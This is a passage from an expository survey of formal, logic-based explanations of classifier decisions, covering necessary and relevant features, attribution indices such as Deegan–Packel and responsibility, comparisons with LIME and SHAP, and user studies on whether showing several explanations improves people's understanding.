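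Every minimal explanation contains all the necessary features and only relevant ones, so these two lists also show whether a single explanation represents the others well. If an explanation has few features beyond the necessary ones and omits few relevant ones, no other explanation can differ from it much. {Credit} fails this test for the loan applicant because it omits the other three features, which are all relevant.

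Finding the necessary features is easy, since a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that this works for any classifier that runs quickly, including a neural network, if each feature has only a few possible values. For a tree with numerical features, trying one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds is enough. They also give an algorithm that finds all the necessary features of a tree's decision in time proportional to the number of features plus the number of nodes.

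Relevant features are harder to find. For a decision tree, a program can list the contrastive explanations and collect every feature that appears in them. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extend this method to numerical features and correct the running time given by Audemard and colleagues, but the corrected time is still polynomial. The problem is NP-complete for free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can merge. Its complexity is unknown for ordered diagrams, which test features in the same order on every path.

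Trees also become difficult when the question goes beyond a single feature's presence:

| Question about one decision of a tree | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is this feature necessary? | Linear time |
| Is this feature relevant? | Polynomial time |
| Do these features appear together in a minimal explanation? | Polynomial time for two features, or any fixed number; NP-complete in general |
| How many minimal explanations contain this feature? | #P-complete, as hard as any problem in a large class of counting problems |

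Capdevielle and Cifuentes also propose a summary of the whole classifier. They call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the class of at least one possible input. They prove that the useful features are exactly those that are necessary for at least one decision, and also exactly those that are relevant to at least one. So if a feature is relevant to one decision, changing it alone would change either that decision or the decision for some other possible input.

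A feature's usefulness score is the number of inputs for which it is necessary. If each condition in the loan rule is a yes-or-no feature, there are 16 possible applicants. Credit and Bank are each necessary for six of them, and Age and Purpose for two each. For a tree with yes-or-no features, computing the score takes time proportional to the square of the tree's size. In tests on housing prices and bicycle rentals, the top feature was the same as SHAP's. On income data the top features always differed, though the top three usually agreed.

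The score does not measure anything about a particular person. Credit has one of the highest usefulness scores, but it is not necessary for the applicant in the example.

The two lists also give little information about that applicant. They show no necessary features and four relevant ones, and they would be the same if each of the four were sufficient alone or if any two were needed together.

### Scores for each feature

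Scores try to show how much each feature matters. Let 𝓜 be the full set of minimal explanations and 𝓜ᵢ the ones that contain feature i. Three scores use only these sets:

- share(i) = |𝓜ᵢ| / |𝓜|
- Deegan–Packel(i) = the sum of 1/|M| over all M in 𝓜ᵢ
- responsibility(i) = the largest value of 1/|M| for any M in 𝓜ᵢ, or 0 if there is none

Audemard and colleagues introduced the share in 2021 as "explanatory importance". Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey call it formal feature attribution in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023). Biradar and colleagues use the plain count |𝓜ᵢ|, known as the Holler–Packel index. This index and the Deegan–Packel index come from the study of voting power, where the minimal sets are coalitions that win a vote but would lose it if any one member left. The responsibility index comes from a measure of causal strength.

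The loan applicant gets these scores:

| Feature | Share | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Purpose | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Credit | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The share does not show that the credit score and the bank balance are each enough alone, while age and purpose are enough only together. The other two scores reflect this difference because they depend on the size of the explanations.

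For the orchid with the explanations {Fragrant, Sympodial} and {Leaves, Large, Sympodial}, the share is more informative:

| Feature | Share | Deegan–Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympodial | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Fragrant | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leaves | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Large | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A feature with a share of 1 is necessary, and one with a share above 0 is relevant, so the shares determine both of the lists described above. The responsibility index gives Sympodial and Fragrant the same score, although only Sympodial is necessary.

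Counting explanations can also reverse the order of importance. In the earlier example, the classifier looks only at whether a student passed the exam, but every explanation for the perfect student except {Passed} consists of ten of the 20 answers. Each answer therefore appears in almost exactly 50% of the explanations, while Passed appears in about 0.0005%. The Deegan–Packel index also reverses the order, with about 9,238 for each answer and 1 for Passed. Responsibility ranks them correctly, with 1 for Passed and 1/10 for each answer. Applying the coverage rule before counting would also have prevented the reversal.

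### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues justify the scores with axioms. The Holler–Packel, Deegan–Packel and responsibility indices all satisfy two of them:

- **Symmetry:** the order in which the features are listed makes no difference.
- **Null Feature:** a feature that appears in no minimal explanation scores 0.

Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel also satisfy Minimal Monotonicity. If every minimal explanation of one decision that contains a given feature is also a minimal explanation of a second decision, this property requires the feature to score at least as high in the second.

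These two indices differ in the total of their scores. Holler–Packel gives a feature one point for each explanation it appears in, so the total is the combined length of all the explanations, which is four for the loan applicant. Deegan–Packel divides one point among the features of each explanation, so the total is the number of explanations, here three. Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies the three axioms and has its particular total. The theorems don't show which total is right, so a lender can't use them to choose between the indices.

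The responsibility index is the only one that satisfies Symmetry, Null Feature and three further axioms:

- **Minimum Size Monotonicity:** a feature scores at least as high when its smallest explanation is at least as small.
- **Unit Efficiency:** a feature that is an explanation by itself scores 1.
- **Contraction:** if several relevant features are merged into one, the merged feature scores no more than they did in total. The scores are equal if the merged features were the smallest explanation for each of them.

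For example, merging the applicant's age and purpose into one feature gives the merged feature a score of 1, the sum of the two separate scores.

It would be convenient if the scores always added up to 1, like percentages. Biradar and colleagues prove that this is incompatible with Symmetry, Null Feature and Minimal Monotonicity together. Two small classifiers are enough to show why:

1. One classifier answers "yes" exactly when f₁ is "yes". For an input with two "yes" values, the only minimal explanation is {f₁}. By Null Feature, f₂ scores 0, so f₁ must score 1.
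2. The other answers "yes" when either feature is "yes". For the same input, the explanations are {f₁} and {f₂}. By Symmetry, each feature must score 1/2.
3. In both cases, {f₁} is the only explanation that contains f₁. Minimal Monotonicity therefore requires f₁ to have the same score in both, which is a contradiction.

The share also breaks Minimal Monotonicity, even though the features' shares need not add up to 1. Suppose another applicant matches the first except for a bank balance of 1,000. This applicant's explanations are {Credit} and {Age, Purpose}, so the credit score's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the credit score alone guarantees the loan for both applicants. Dividing by the number of explanations doesn't change how features rank within one decision, but it makes comparing shares across decisions misleading.

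### Different explanations with the same scores

A score for each feature can't show which features work together. Suppose two decisions each depend on four features:

| | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal explanations | {A, B} and {C, D} | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| Share of every feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deegan–Packel score of every feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility of every feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
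| Do A and B together guarantee the decision? | Yes | No |
| Can changing A and B alter the decision? | No | Yes |

No calculation from these scores can distinguish the two decisions, but someone who wants to contest one of them may need to know which it is.

The same problem affects the test for bias. If only one feature is protected, its share is enough, because the decision is biased exactly when that share is 1. But suppose two are protected, A (gender) and B (hometown). The first decision is unbiased because its explanation {C, D} contains neither, while the second is biased because both of its explanations contain at least one. An auditor who sees only the scores can't tell which decision is biased.

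Reporting how often each pair of features appears together would distinguish these two decisions, but it would not distinguish every two decisions with different explanations. With six features, one decision could have the explanations {A, C, E}, {A, D, F}, {B, C, F} and {B, D, E}, and another could have {B, C, E}, {A, D, E}, {A, C, F} and {B, D, F}. Each feature and each pair appears as often in the first list as in the second, yet the lists have no explanation in common. The complete reason does distinguish them, because it keeps the explanations themselves.

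### Comparisons with LIME and SHAP

Yu and colleagues compared the share with the scores from LIME and SHAP. In one example, a small ensemble of trees predicts that a person earns less than $50,000. The minimal explanations are {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}. Education appears in both, so its share is 1, but neither LIME nor SHAP ranks it highest. Both tools also give weight to the person's family relationship, which is in neither explanation.

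For a larger test, they trained boosted trees on 11 public datasets and listed every minimal explanation for every test instance. They scaled the absolute LIME and SHAP scores to between 0 and 1, then added up their differences from the shares across all features. Across datasets, the average total difference ranged from 1.39 to 5.13 for LIME and from 1.40 to 4.76 for SHAP. The rankings also differed, with agreement with the shares never above 0.22 for LIME or 0.27 for SHAP on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

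Yu and colleagues call these differences errors, which assumes that the share is the correct measure of importance. The loan and exam examples give reasons to doubt that assumption. The experiment still shows that LIME and SHAP measure something different, so a user can't treat their scores as estimates of how many explanations contain a feature.

The experiments by Biradar and colleagues have a clearer standard of correctness because they used classifiers built to hide a known bias. These classifiers use only a sensitive feature when an input looks like real data, and harmless features otherwise. LIME and SHAP test many artificial inputs, so most of the behaviour they sample is harmless.

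One dataset covered 6,172 criminal defendants, with race as the sensitive feature. Biradar and colleagues listed all the minimal explanations of each test decision and ranked the features by each index. The table shows how often race came first when the unbiased part of the classifier used two harmless features.

| | The tool under attack | Responsibility | Holler–Packel | Deegan–Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
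| Attack on LIME | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Attack on SHAP | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

LIME never ranked race in the top three. On the German credit data, with gender as the sensitive feature, all three indices ranked gender first in at least 87% of cases.

However, the rankings allow ties, which makes the responsibility index look better than it is. It also put each harmless feature first for about 60% of the defendants, so for at least half of them race shared first place with a harmless feature. The other two indices put each harmless feature first only about 15% of the time, which makes them better at exposing this bias. The attacks were also designed to fool LIME and SHAP, so the results don't show that the indices would withstand an attack designed to fool them. The exam example suggests one such attack, in which a provider could reduce a decisive feature's share by recording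 the same facts in many other features.

### When the list is too long to finish

For decision trees, Audemard and colleagues could usually calculate the shares without listing the explanations. For other classifiers, Yu and colleagues list explanations until time runs out and calculate the shares from those found.

They tested this on images reduced to 100 pixels, for which they could also calculate the exact shares. The table gives the total difference from the exact shares, averaged over 15 images per dataset.

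| Images | LIME | SHAP | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 3 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 17.3 | 17.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

For full-size images with 784 pixels, the early estimates could only be compared with the result after two hours, which is itself an estimate. It is not yet known whether the estimates always approach the true shares this quickly.

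Surprisingly, it is best to start by searching for contrastive explanations. The program picks a small set of features to change and keeps the rest fixed. At first, the fixed features nearly always guarantee the decision, so the program trims them to a minimal explanation. Each new set of features to change includes at least one from every minimal explanation found so far, so the next explanation has to leave those features out. This makes the early explanations varied and the estimated shares more accurate.

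This search slows down once most proposals turn out to be contrastive explanations. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, therefore switch to searching for minimal explanations directly. Their program compares the 50 most recent explanations of each kind. It switches when the minimal ones are on average at least twice as long as the contrastive ones, or when the size of a new contrastive explanation is within one feature of the recent average.

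They tested the program on 75 images, headlines and tweets. Computing the exact shares took 3,510 seconds on average with the switch and 19,312 seconds with the contrastive search alone. Searching for minimal explanations from the start was slightly faster, at 3,255 seconds, but gave worse estimates early on. The switch therefore suits a user who may stop the program at any moment.

A complete list of contrastive explanations does not make exact shares easy to calculate. Yu and colleagues state that the problem is #P-hard even when every contrastive explanation has only two features. Their proof miscounts the explanations in one of its steps, but the result is correct, and a shorter argument establishes it:

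1. Suppose a decision has N minimal explanations, and all its contrastive explanations are pairs. Finding N is known to be #P-hard.
2. Add a new feature z, and make z and each old feature a further contrastive pair.
3. By hitting-set duality, a minimal explanation of the new decision either contains z and one of the N old explanations, or leaves out z and contains every old feature.
4. There are now N + 1 minimal explanations, and z appears in N of them. Its share is N/(N + 1), which reveals N.

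A program that could calculate shares quickly could therefore also count minimal explanations quickly.

Shares from an unfinished list can mislead. Any share above 0 proves that the feature is relevant, but a share of 0 may only mean that the program hasn't yet found an explanation containing it. A share of 1 doesn't prove that a feature is necessary, but checking whether changing that feature alone can change the decision would settle this.

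### Shapley values for sufficient sets

Létoffé and colleagues apply Shapley values, the mathematics behind SHAP, to sufficient sets. Shapley values divide the result of a game among its players. SHAP fixes the features one at a time, records how much each changes the model's average prediction, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

Their example of how this can mislead is a model that predicts a number from two binary features. It predicts 1 whenever f₁ = 1. When f₁ = 0, it predicts −0.5 if f₂ = 0 and 1.5 if f₂ = 1. For the instance (1, 1), the only minimal explanation is {f₁}.

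| Order | Average prediction | Change from f₁ | Change from f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, then f₂ | 0.75 → 1 → 1 | +0.25 | 0 |
| f₂, then f₁ | 0.75 → 1.25 → 1 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| Shapley value | | 0 | 0.25 |

The feature that guarantees the prediction scores 0, and the irrelevant feature scores 0.25.

To correct this, Létoffé and colleagues assign the value 1 to sufficient sets of features and 0 to all others. A feature's score is the share of orders in which, when features are added one at a time, adding it makes the set sufficient. The score is 0 exactly when the feature is irrelevant. It also equals the share of test orders in which the feature is the first one the deletion algorithm has to keep.

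For the loan applicant, Credit and Bank each score 5/12, and Age and Purpose each score 1/12. These scores distinguish the features that are enough alone from those that are not, and they always add up to 1. The impossibility proof therefore implies that they violate Minimal Monotonicity, so they are no safer than shares for comparing different decisions. They also give every feature 1/4 both when the explanations are {A, B} and {C, D} and when they are {A, C} and {B, D}.

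Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the exact scores. The tool nuSHAP estimates them from random orderings of the features, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both and concentrating on the top five features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.84 for a dataset of irises, 0.05 to 0.08 for one of insurance customers, and 0 for handwritten digits. They conclude that the tools have "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the irises but fair for several of the larger datasets. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per image and SHAP took 281.

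Checking sufficiency on a sample brings back the problem of false explanations. In the earlier example where {f₂ = 0} was the only minimal explanation on the sample, the corrected score for f₁ would be 0, although changing f₁ alone changes the class.

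## Do people understand a decision better with several explanations?

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare people who see one abductive explanation of a decision with people who see several. The closest evidence comes from studies of explanations that use image regions, counterfactuals or feature scores. It suggests that several explanations can help, mainly when the display shows how they are related or what each one leaves open.

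### The usual case for brevity

Papers on minimal explanations often justify short ones by the limits of human attention. *Logic-Based Explainability* and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* both call these limits "well-known". Cooper and Amgoud give them as a reason to keep only one of several explanations with the same coverage, and Izza and colleagues use them to argue for probabilistic explanations. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) cites a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller as evidence.

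Miller's best-known finding, that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, doesn't show how well they understand a classifier's decision. A reader with an explanation on the screen doesn't need to memorise it. The finding also doesn't limit the number of explanations, since several explanations can mention only a few features, as with the loan applicant's three, which mention four in total.

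In one of the 2022 paper's experiments, on spam email, tolerating a few exceptions cut the average explanation from ten features to five. That brings it within Miller's limit of seven plus or minus two, but the experiment measured the length of the explanations, not whether anyone understood them better. Amgoud and Cooper likewise judge one family of counterfactual explanations more compatible with human preferences because there are fewer of them and they are more compact.

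A different argument is that people prefer a single coherent explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which looks for conflicting explanations of how neural networks work internally, cites psychological research on this preference and adds that incompatible explanations create ambiguity. However, the minimal explanations of a decision are compatible. {Credit} and {Bank} each guarantee the loan on their own, so the argument is a weak reason to hide either.

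### Tests of shorter and longer explanations

Some experiments favour shorter explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants, in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. For *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), researchers asked 130 people to compare explanations of how a program had scheduled meetings, and the participants clearly preferred the shorter ones. But the questions were which explanation was easier to understand and which they would give to others, so the study didn't test how well people understood the explanations.

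Ratings can also favour longer explanations. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions that mentioned one, two or three features. Participants rated the one-feature explanations understandable in fewer than 75% of cases, compared with more than 80% for the longer ones. They rated one feature sufficiently detailed in about 35% of cases, compared with 50% for two and 60% for three. A rule that shows only the smallest explanations would give the loan applicant {Credit} or {Bank}, which each have one feature, the length these participants rated lowest. However, the study's explanations came from LIME and counterfactuals, so none of them guaranteed a decision.

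*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports a direct test of understanding. The researchers taught about 100 people logical rules, such as when a cactus grows slowly. For each rule, participants saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw full explanations. For the other groups, the researchers removed irrelevant details, merged details that had the same effect (such as "water or mud"), or did both.

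Participants who saw explanations with merged details were significantly more accurate than those who saw full explanations, whether or not details were also removed. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. The group with both changes answered faster than the group with merging alone, so the researchers credit removal with the gain in speed. They report no significant gain in speed from removal alone, but that group had only 15 people.

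The way this experiment shortened explanations resembles judging minimality on a sample. In one example, a flower has a scent only if its leaves are spiky, but the shortened explanation omits this condition because every flower in the set has spiky leaves. The test cases came from the same set used to decide what was irrelevant, so participants never saw a case where the omission would have misled them.

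All these experiments change the length of one explanation, but a list of minimal explanations can also have more entries. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) treats length and number as separate sources of difficulty in sets of if-then rules, and varies the number of lines independently of the number of terms in a line.

### Several regions of one image

Shitole, Li and colleagues come closest to testing whether several minimal explanations help in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020). The usual explanation of an image classifier's decision is a single heatmap, which colours each part of the image by its importance. Shitole and colleagues argue that one heatmap doesn't show that other parts of the image would also have been enough for the same classification.

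They divided each of 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into 49 square patches. They then looked for minimal sets of patches that were enough for a neural network called VGGNet. A region N of an image x qualifies if

f(N) ≥ 0.9 × f(x)

where f is the network's confidence in the class it gave the full image, and the patches outside N are black.

This is weaker than the guarantee of an abductive explanation, because Shitole and colleagues tested only black patches in their main experiments and blurred patches in a further comparison.

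There are too many sets of patches to try them all, so they used a beam search. It starts with the patches that a heatmap ranks highest, adds one patch at a time to each region, and keeps the most promising regions at every step, up to 15 in the widest search. For about 80% of the images, beam search found a qualifying region of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image. Two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, found one for only about 50%.

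Shitole and colleagues then counted how many clearly different regions each image had. They used two standards, one that allowed no shared patches and one that allowed two regions to share a single patch. The results for the widest search are as follows:

| | No shared patch | At most one shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of regions, as reported | 1.87 | 4.51 |
| Most common number, as reported | 2 | 3 |
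| Images with one region | 79% | 59% |
| Images with two | 15% | 16% |
| Images with three | 2% | 8% |
| Images with four | 1% | 5% |
| Images with five | 0% | 2% |

The first two rows come from one of the paper's tables and the rest from another, and the two contradict each other. If 79% of images have one region, the most common number of regions can't be two. The percentages in that column imply a mean of about 1.2, but the reported mean is 1.87. In the other column, the percentages leave out 10% of the images. Even if all of these had 15 regions, the most this search can return, the mean would be just under 3, below the reported 4.51.

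The paper's conclusion that images have on average two or five explanations is therefore unreliable. According to the percentages, about 18% of images have at least two regions with no patch in common, and at least 31% have two or more that share at most one patch. These figures still support the claim that a single region can be an incomplete explanation, but only for a minority of images.

Neither standard counts all the minimal regions, because many overlap heavily. In the tree with 20 main questions and 20 backups, all of the roughly one million minimal explanations contain the final question. Only one would count if explanations may not share any feature, and two would count if they may share one.

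### Choosing three regions and drawing them as a graph

The search often found many similar regions, and Shitole and colleagues did not want to overwhelm people with them. They chose three that overlapped as little as possible. For a selection X, they measured the largest overlap between any two of its regions:

ψ(X) = max |Nᵢ ∩ Nⱼ|, for different regions Nᵢ and Nⱼ in X

Finding the three regions with the smallest ψ could take a long search, so they used a greedy method. It picks one region, then repeatedly adds the one whose largest overlap with any region already chosen is smallest.

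This rule prevents a display from showing three nearly identical explanations, but it can still omit an important one. The loan applicant's three explanations share no features, so every pair is equally diverse. A lender with room for only two could show {Credit} and {Bank} and leave out age.

Shitole and colleagues drew the three regions at the top of a diagram they call a structured attention graph. Below each region are the smaller regions left after deleting one patch, each labelled with the network's confidence. The graph continues downwards until the confidence falls below 40%. A large drop in confidence means the deleted patch mattered in that combination of patches.

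One graph shows why the network misclassified an image of a seashore as a shopping cart. A fence on the shore looks like a cart, and the network also used the fence's reflection. Its confidence was over 83% with both visible and 52% with only the fence. The reflection alone was not enough. A list of minimal regions would not show how much the reflection added to the network's confidence.

The same kind of graph would be less informative for exact explanations. Removing either feature from {Age, Purpose} means the decision is no longer guaranteed, so every branch would show the same result. The graph would need a graded measure, such as precision, to show how much each removal matters.

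### What the graph helped students to predict

Shitole and colleagues randomly divided 60 engineering students at their university into three groups. One group used the graph, one used Grad-CAM heatmaps, and one used I-GOS heatmaps. For each of ten images, students saw two copies with different parts covered and had to choose the copy that the network would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

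Students using the graph got 8.6 of the ten questions right on average, compared with 5.4 for those using I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those using Grad-CAM heatmaps, and the differences were highly significant. Students with the graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident either way. The graph took longer to use than the heatmaps.

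Guessing would give five correct answers out of ten, so the heatmaps hardly helped with this task. The graph had advantages besides showing more regions. It gave the network's confidence for many partly covered versions of the image, and the questions were about very similar information for new versions. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the related parts of the graph.

A further experiment with 40 new students separated some of these effects. One group saw the graph but could not click. The other could click but saw only the minimal regions at the top, without the smaller ones below. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full display. The group that could not click still scored significantly higher than students given either heatmap.

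The students who saw only the minimal regions were the most like readers given a list of minimal explanations. They answered faster but less accurately than those with the full display. Shitole and colleagues don't report a test comparing them with the students who saw heatmaps, and no group saw just one region. The experiment therefore supports showing how explanations are related, but it can't show whether three minimal explanations are better than one. It is also uncertain whether people outside an engineering department would use the graph equally well.

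### Several counterfactuals

The evidence for counterfactuals is more direct. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which giving people several counterfactuals improved their understanding and satisfaction. This is encouraging for lists of contrastive explanations, which also describe how a decision could change. It is weaker evidence for lists of minimal abductive explanations, because readers may find it easier to compare several ways of changing a decision than several sets of features that each guarantee it.

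An explanation can also combine many alternatives into a range. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI model. Some saw a counterfactual with exact values, others one with ranges, others feature scores, and others no explanation.

When participants could see the model's prediction, only those given ranges estimated the true price significantly better than those given no explanation. They also chose to rely on the model more often when they had all the information about the house. But no type of explanation significantly helped participants predict the model's output, which is the better test of whether they understood the model.

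Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the types of explanation. On the first task, exact counterfactuals narrowly missed significance against no explanation (p = 0.079). The evidence that ranges beat exact counterfactuals is therefore weak, and the paper goes too far in concluding that ranges are clearly superior.

### What readers fill in for themselves

A reader who sees one explanation may draw conclusions that don't follow from it, as the loan applicant could from {Age, Purpose}. Xuan and colleagues measured how often this happens with other kinds of explanation. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for disease risk predictions. For each kind, participants answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" for one statement that the explanation settled and one that it did not.

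For statements that could be judged from the explanation, accuracy ranged from 50% with a description of the whole model to 85% with a chart of how two features affected the prediction. For the others, the correct answer was "cannot infer", and people did much worse. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% answered correctly. A typical mistake was to assume that the features in a counterfactual were the most important.

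Explanations that people found easy were often the most misleading. Participants best understood what the chart and the scores for overall feature importance showed, but they were less likely to notice what these left out than what counterfactuals left out. Among participants given the importance scores or the model description, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were also significantly more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell.

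None of these explanations was abductive. But {Credit} is about as easy to read as an explanation can be, and this result suggests that readers may still conclude from it that nothing else mattered.

### Pairs of explanations that correct each other

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a second explanation to correct the likely misreading of the first. The second explanation should add something new without repetition, give a broader or more detailed view, and share enough with the first for a reader to connect them.

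They express the balance between new and shared information as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where X is the first explanation and Y the second. H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, I(X; Y) is what the two have in common, and IG(Y, X) is what Y adds. The best pair has some overlap, but not much. The formula is more a guide to design than a measurement, because the paper gives no single way to calculate H, and suggests indicators such as length and the number of new concepts.

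One example concerns a person's predicted risk of a heart attack. Feature scores might show that cholesterol contributes most to this risk, which could suggest that lowering cholesterol would be enough to reduce it. A counterfactual might show that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. Alone, the counterfactual could make those two factors look the most important, but the scores show that cholesterol contributes more.

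For the loan applicant, a minimal explanation and a contrastive one could make a similar pair. From the minimal explanation {Age, Purpose}, a reader might infer that a younger applicant would have been refused. The contrastive explanation {Credit, Bank, Age} shows that a refusal would also have required a lower score and balance. Any such pair is connected by at least one shared feature, here Age, because of hitting-set duality.

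Xuan and colleagues might reject this pair by their own criteria, because they consider decision rules and counterfactuals largely redundant together. The two complete lists are redundant, since each determines the other, but with only one explanation from each list, neither can be worked out from the other. Xuan and colleagues left user studies of their proposal to future work.

### Saying what an explanation leaves open

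In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw three kinds of explanation separately, then together on one screen. The combined screen contained the answer to every question, but it did not reliably correct their earlier mistakes. Participants tended to settle on one explanation and either ignore the others or use them to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered questions with further explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes either.

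The researchers then built a chatbot that told people when an explanation could not answer their question, and why, before showing them one that could. They tested it with 316 participants, who each studied either feature scores or curves showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. The table gives the share of questions beyond the explanation's scope that people correctly answered with "cannot tell".

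| | Explanation only | Chatbot states its limits | Chatbot states its limits and adds another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Participants took this test without the chatbot, so they had to rely on what they had learned. People may have become more willing to choose "cannot tell" after often hearing that an explanation couldn't answer their question, but that would not explain why accuracy with the full chatbot also rose on questions that the explanation did answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature scores. However, the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. No group in this experiment received additional explanations without a statement of limits, so the evidence that extra explanations alone are not enough comes from the nine interviews.

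A lender could apply the same method to minimal explanations. After giving {Age, Purpose}, it could say that this explanation does not show whether the credit score alone would have been enough, and then give {Credit}. The applicant would then have a reason to read the second explanation as a separate ground for the loan, not as a correction or repetition of the first.
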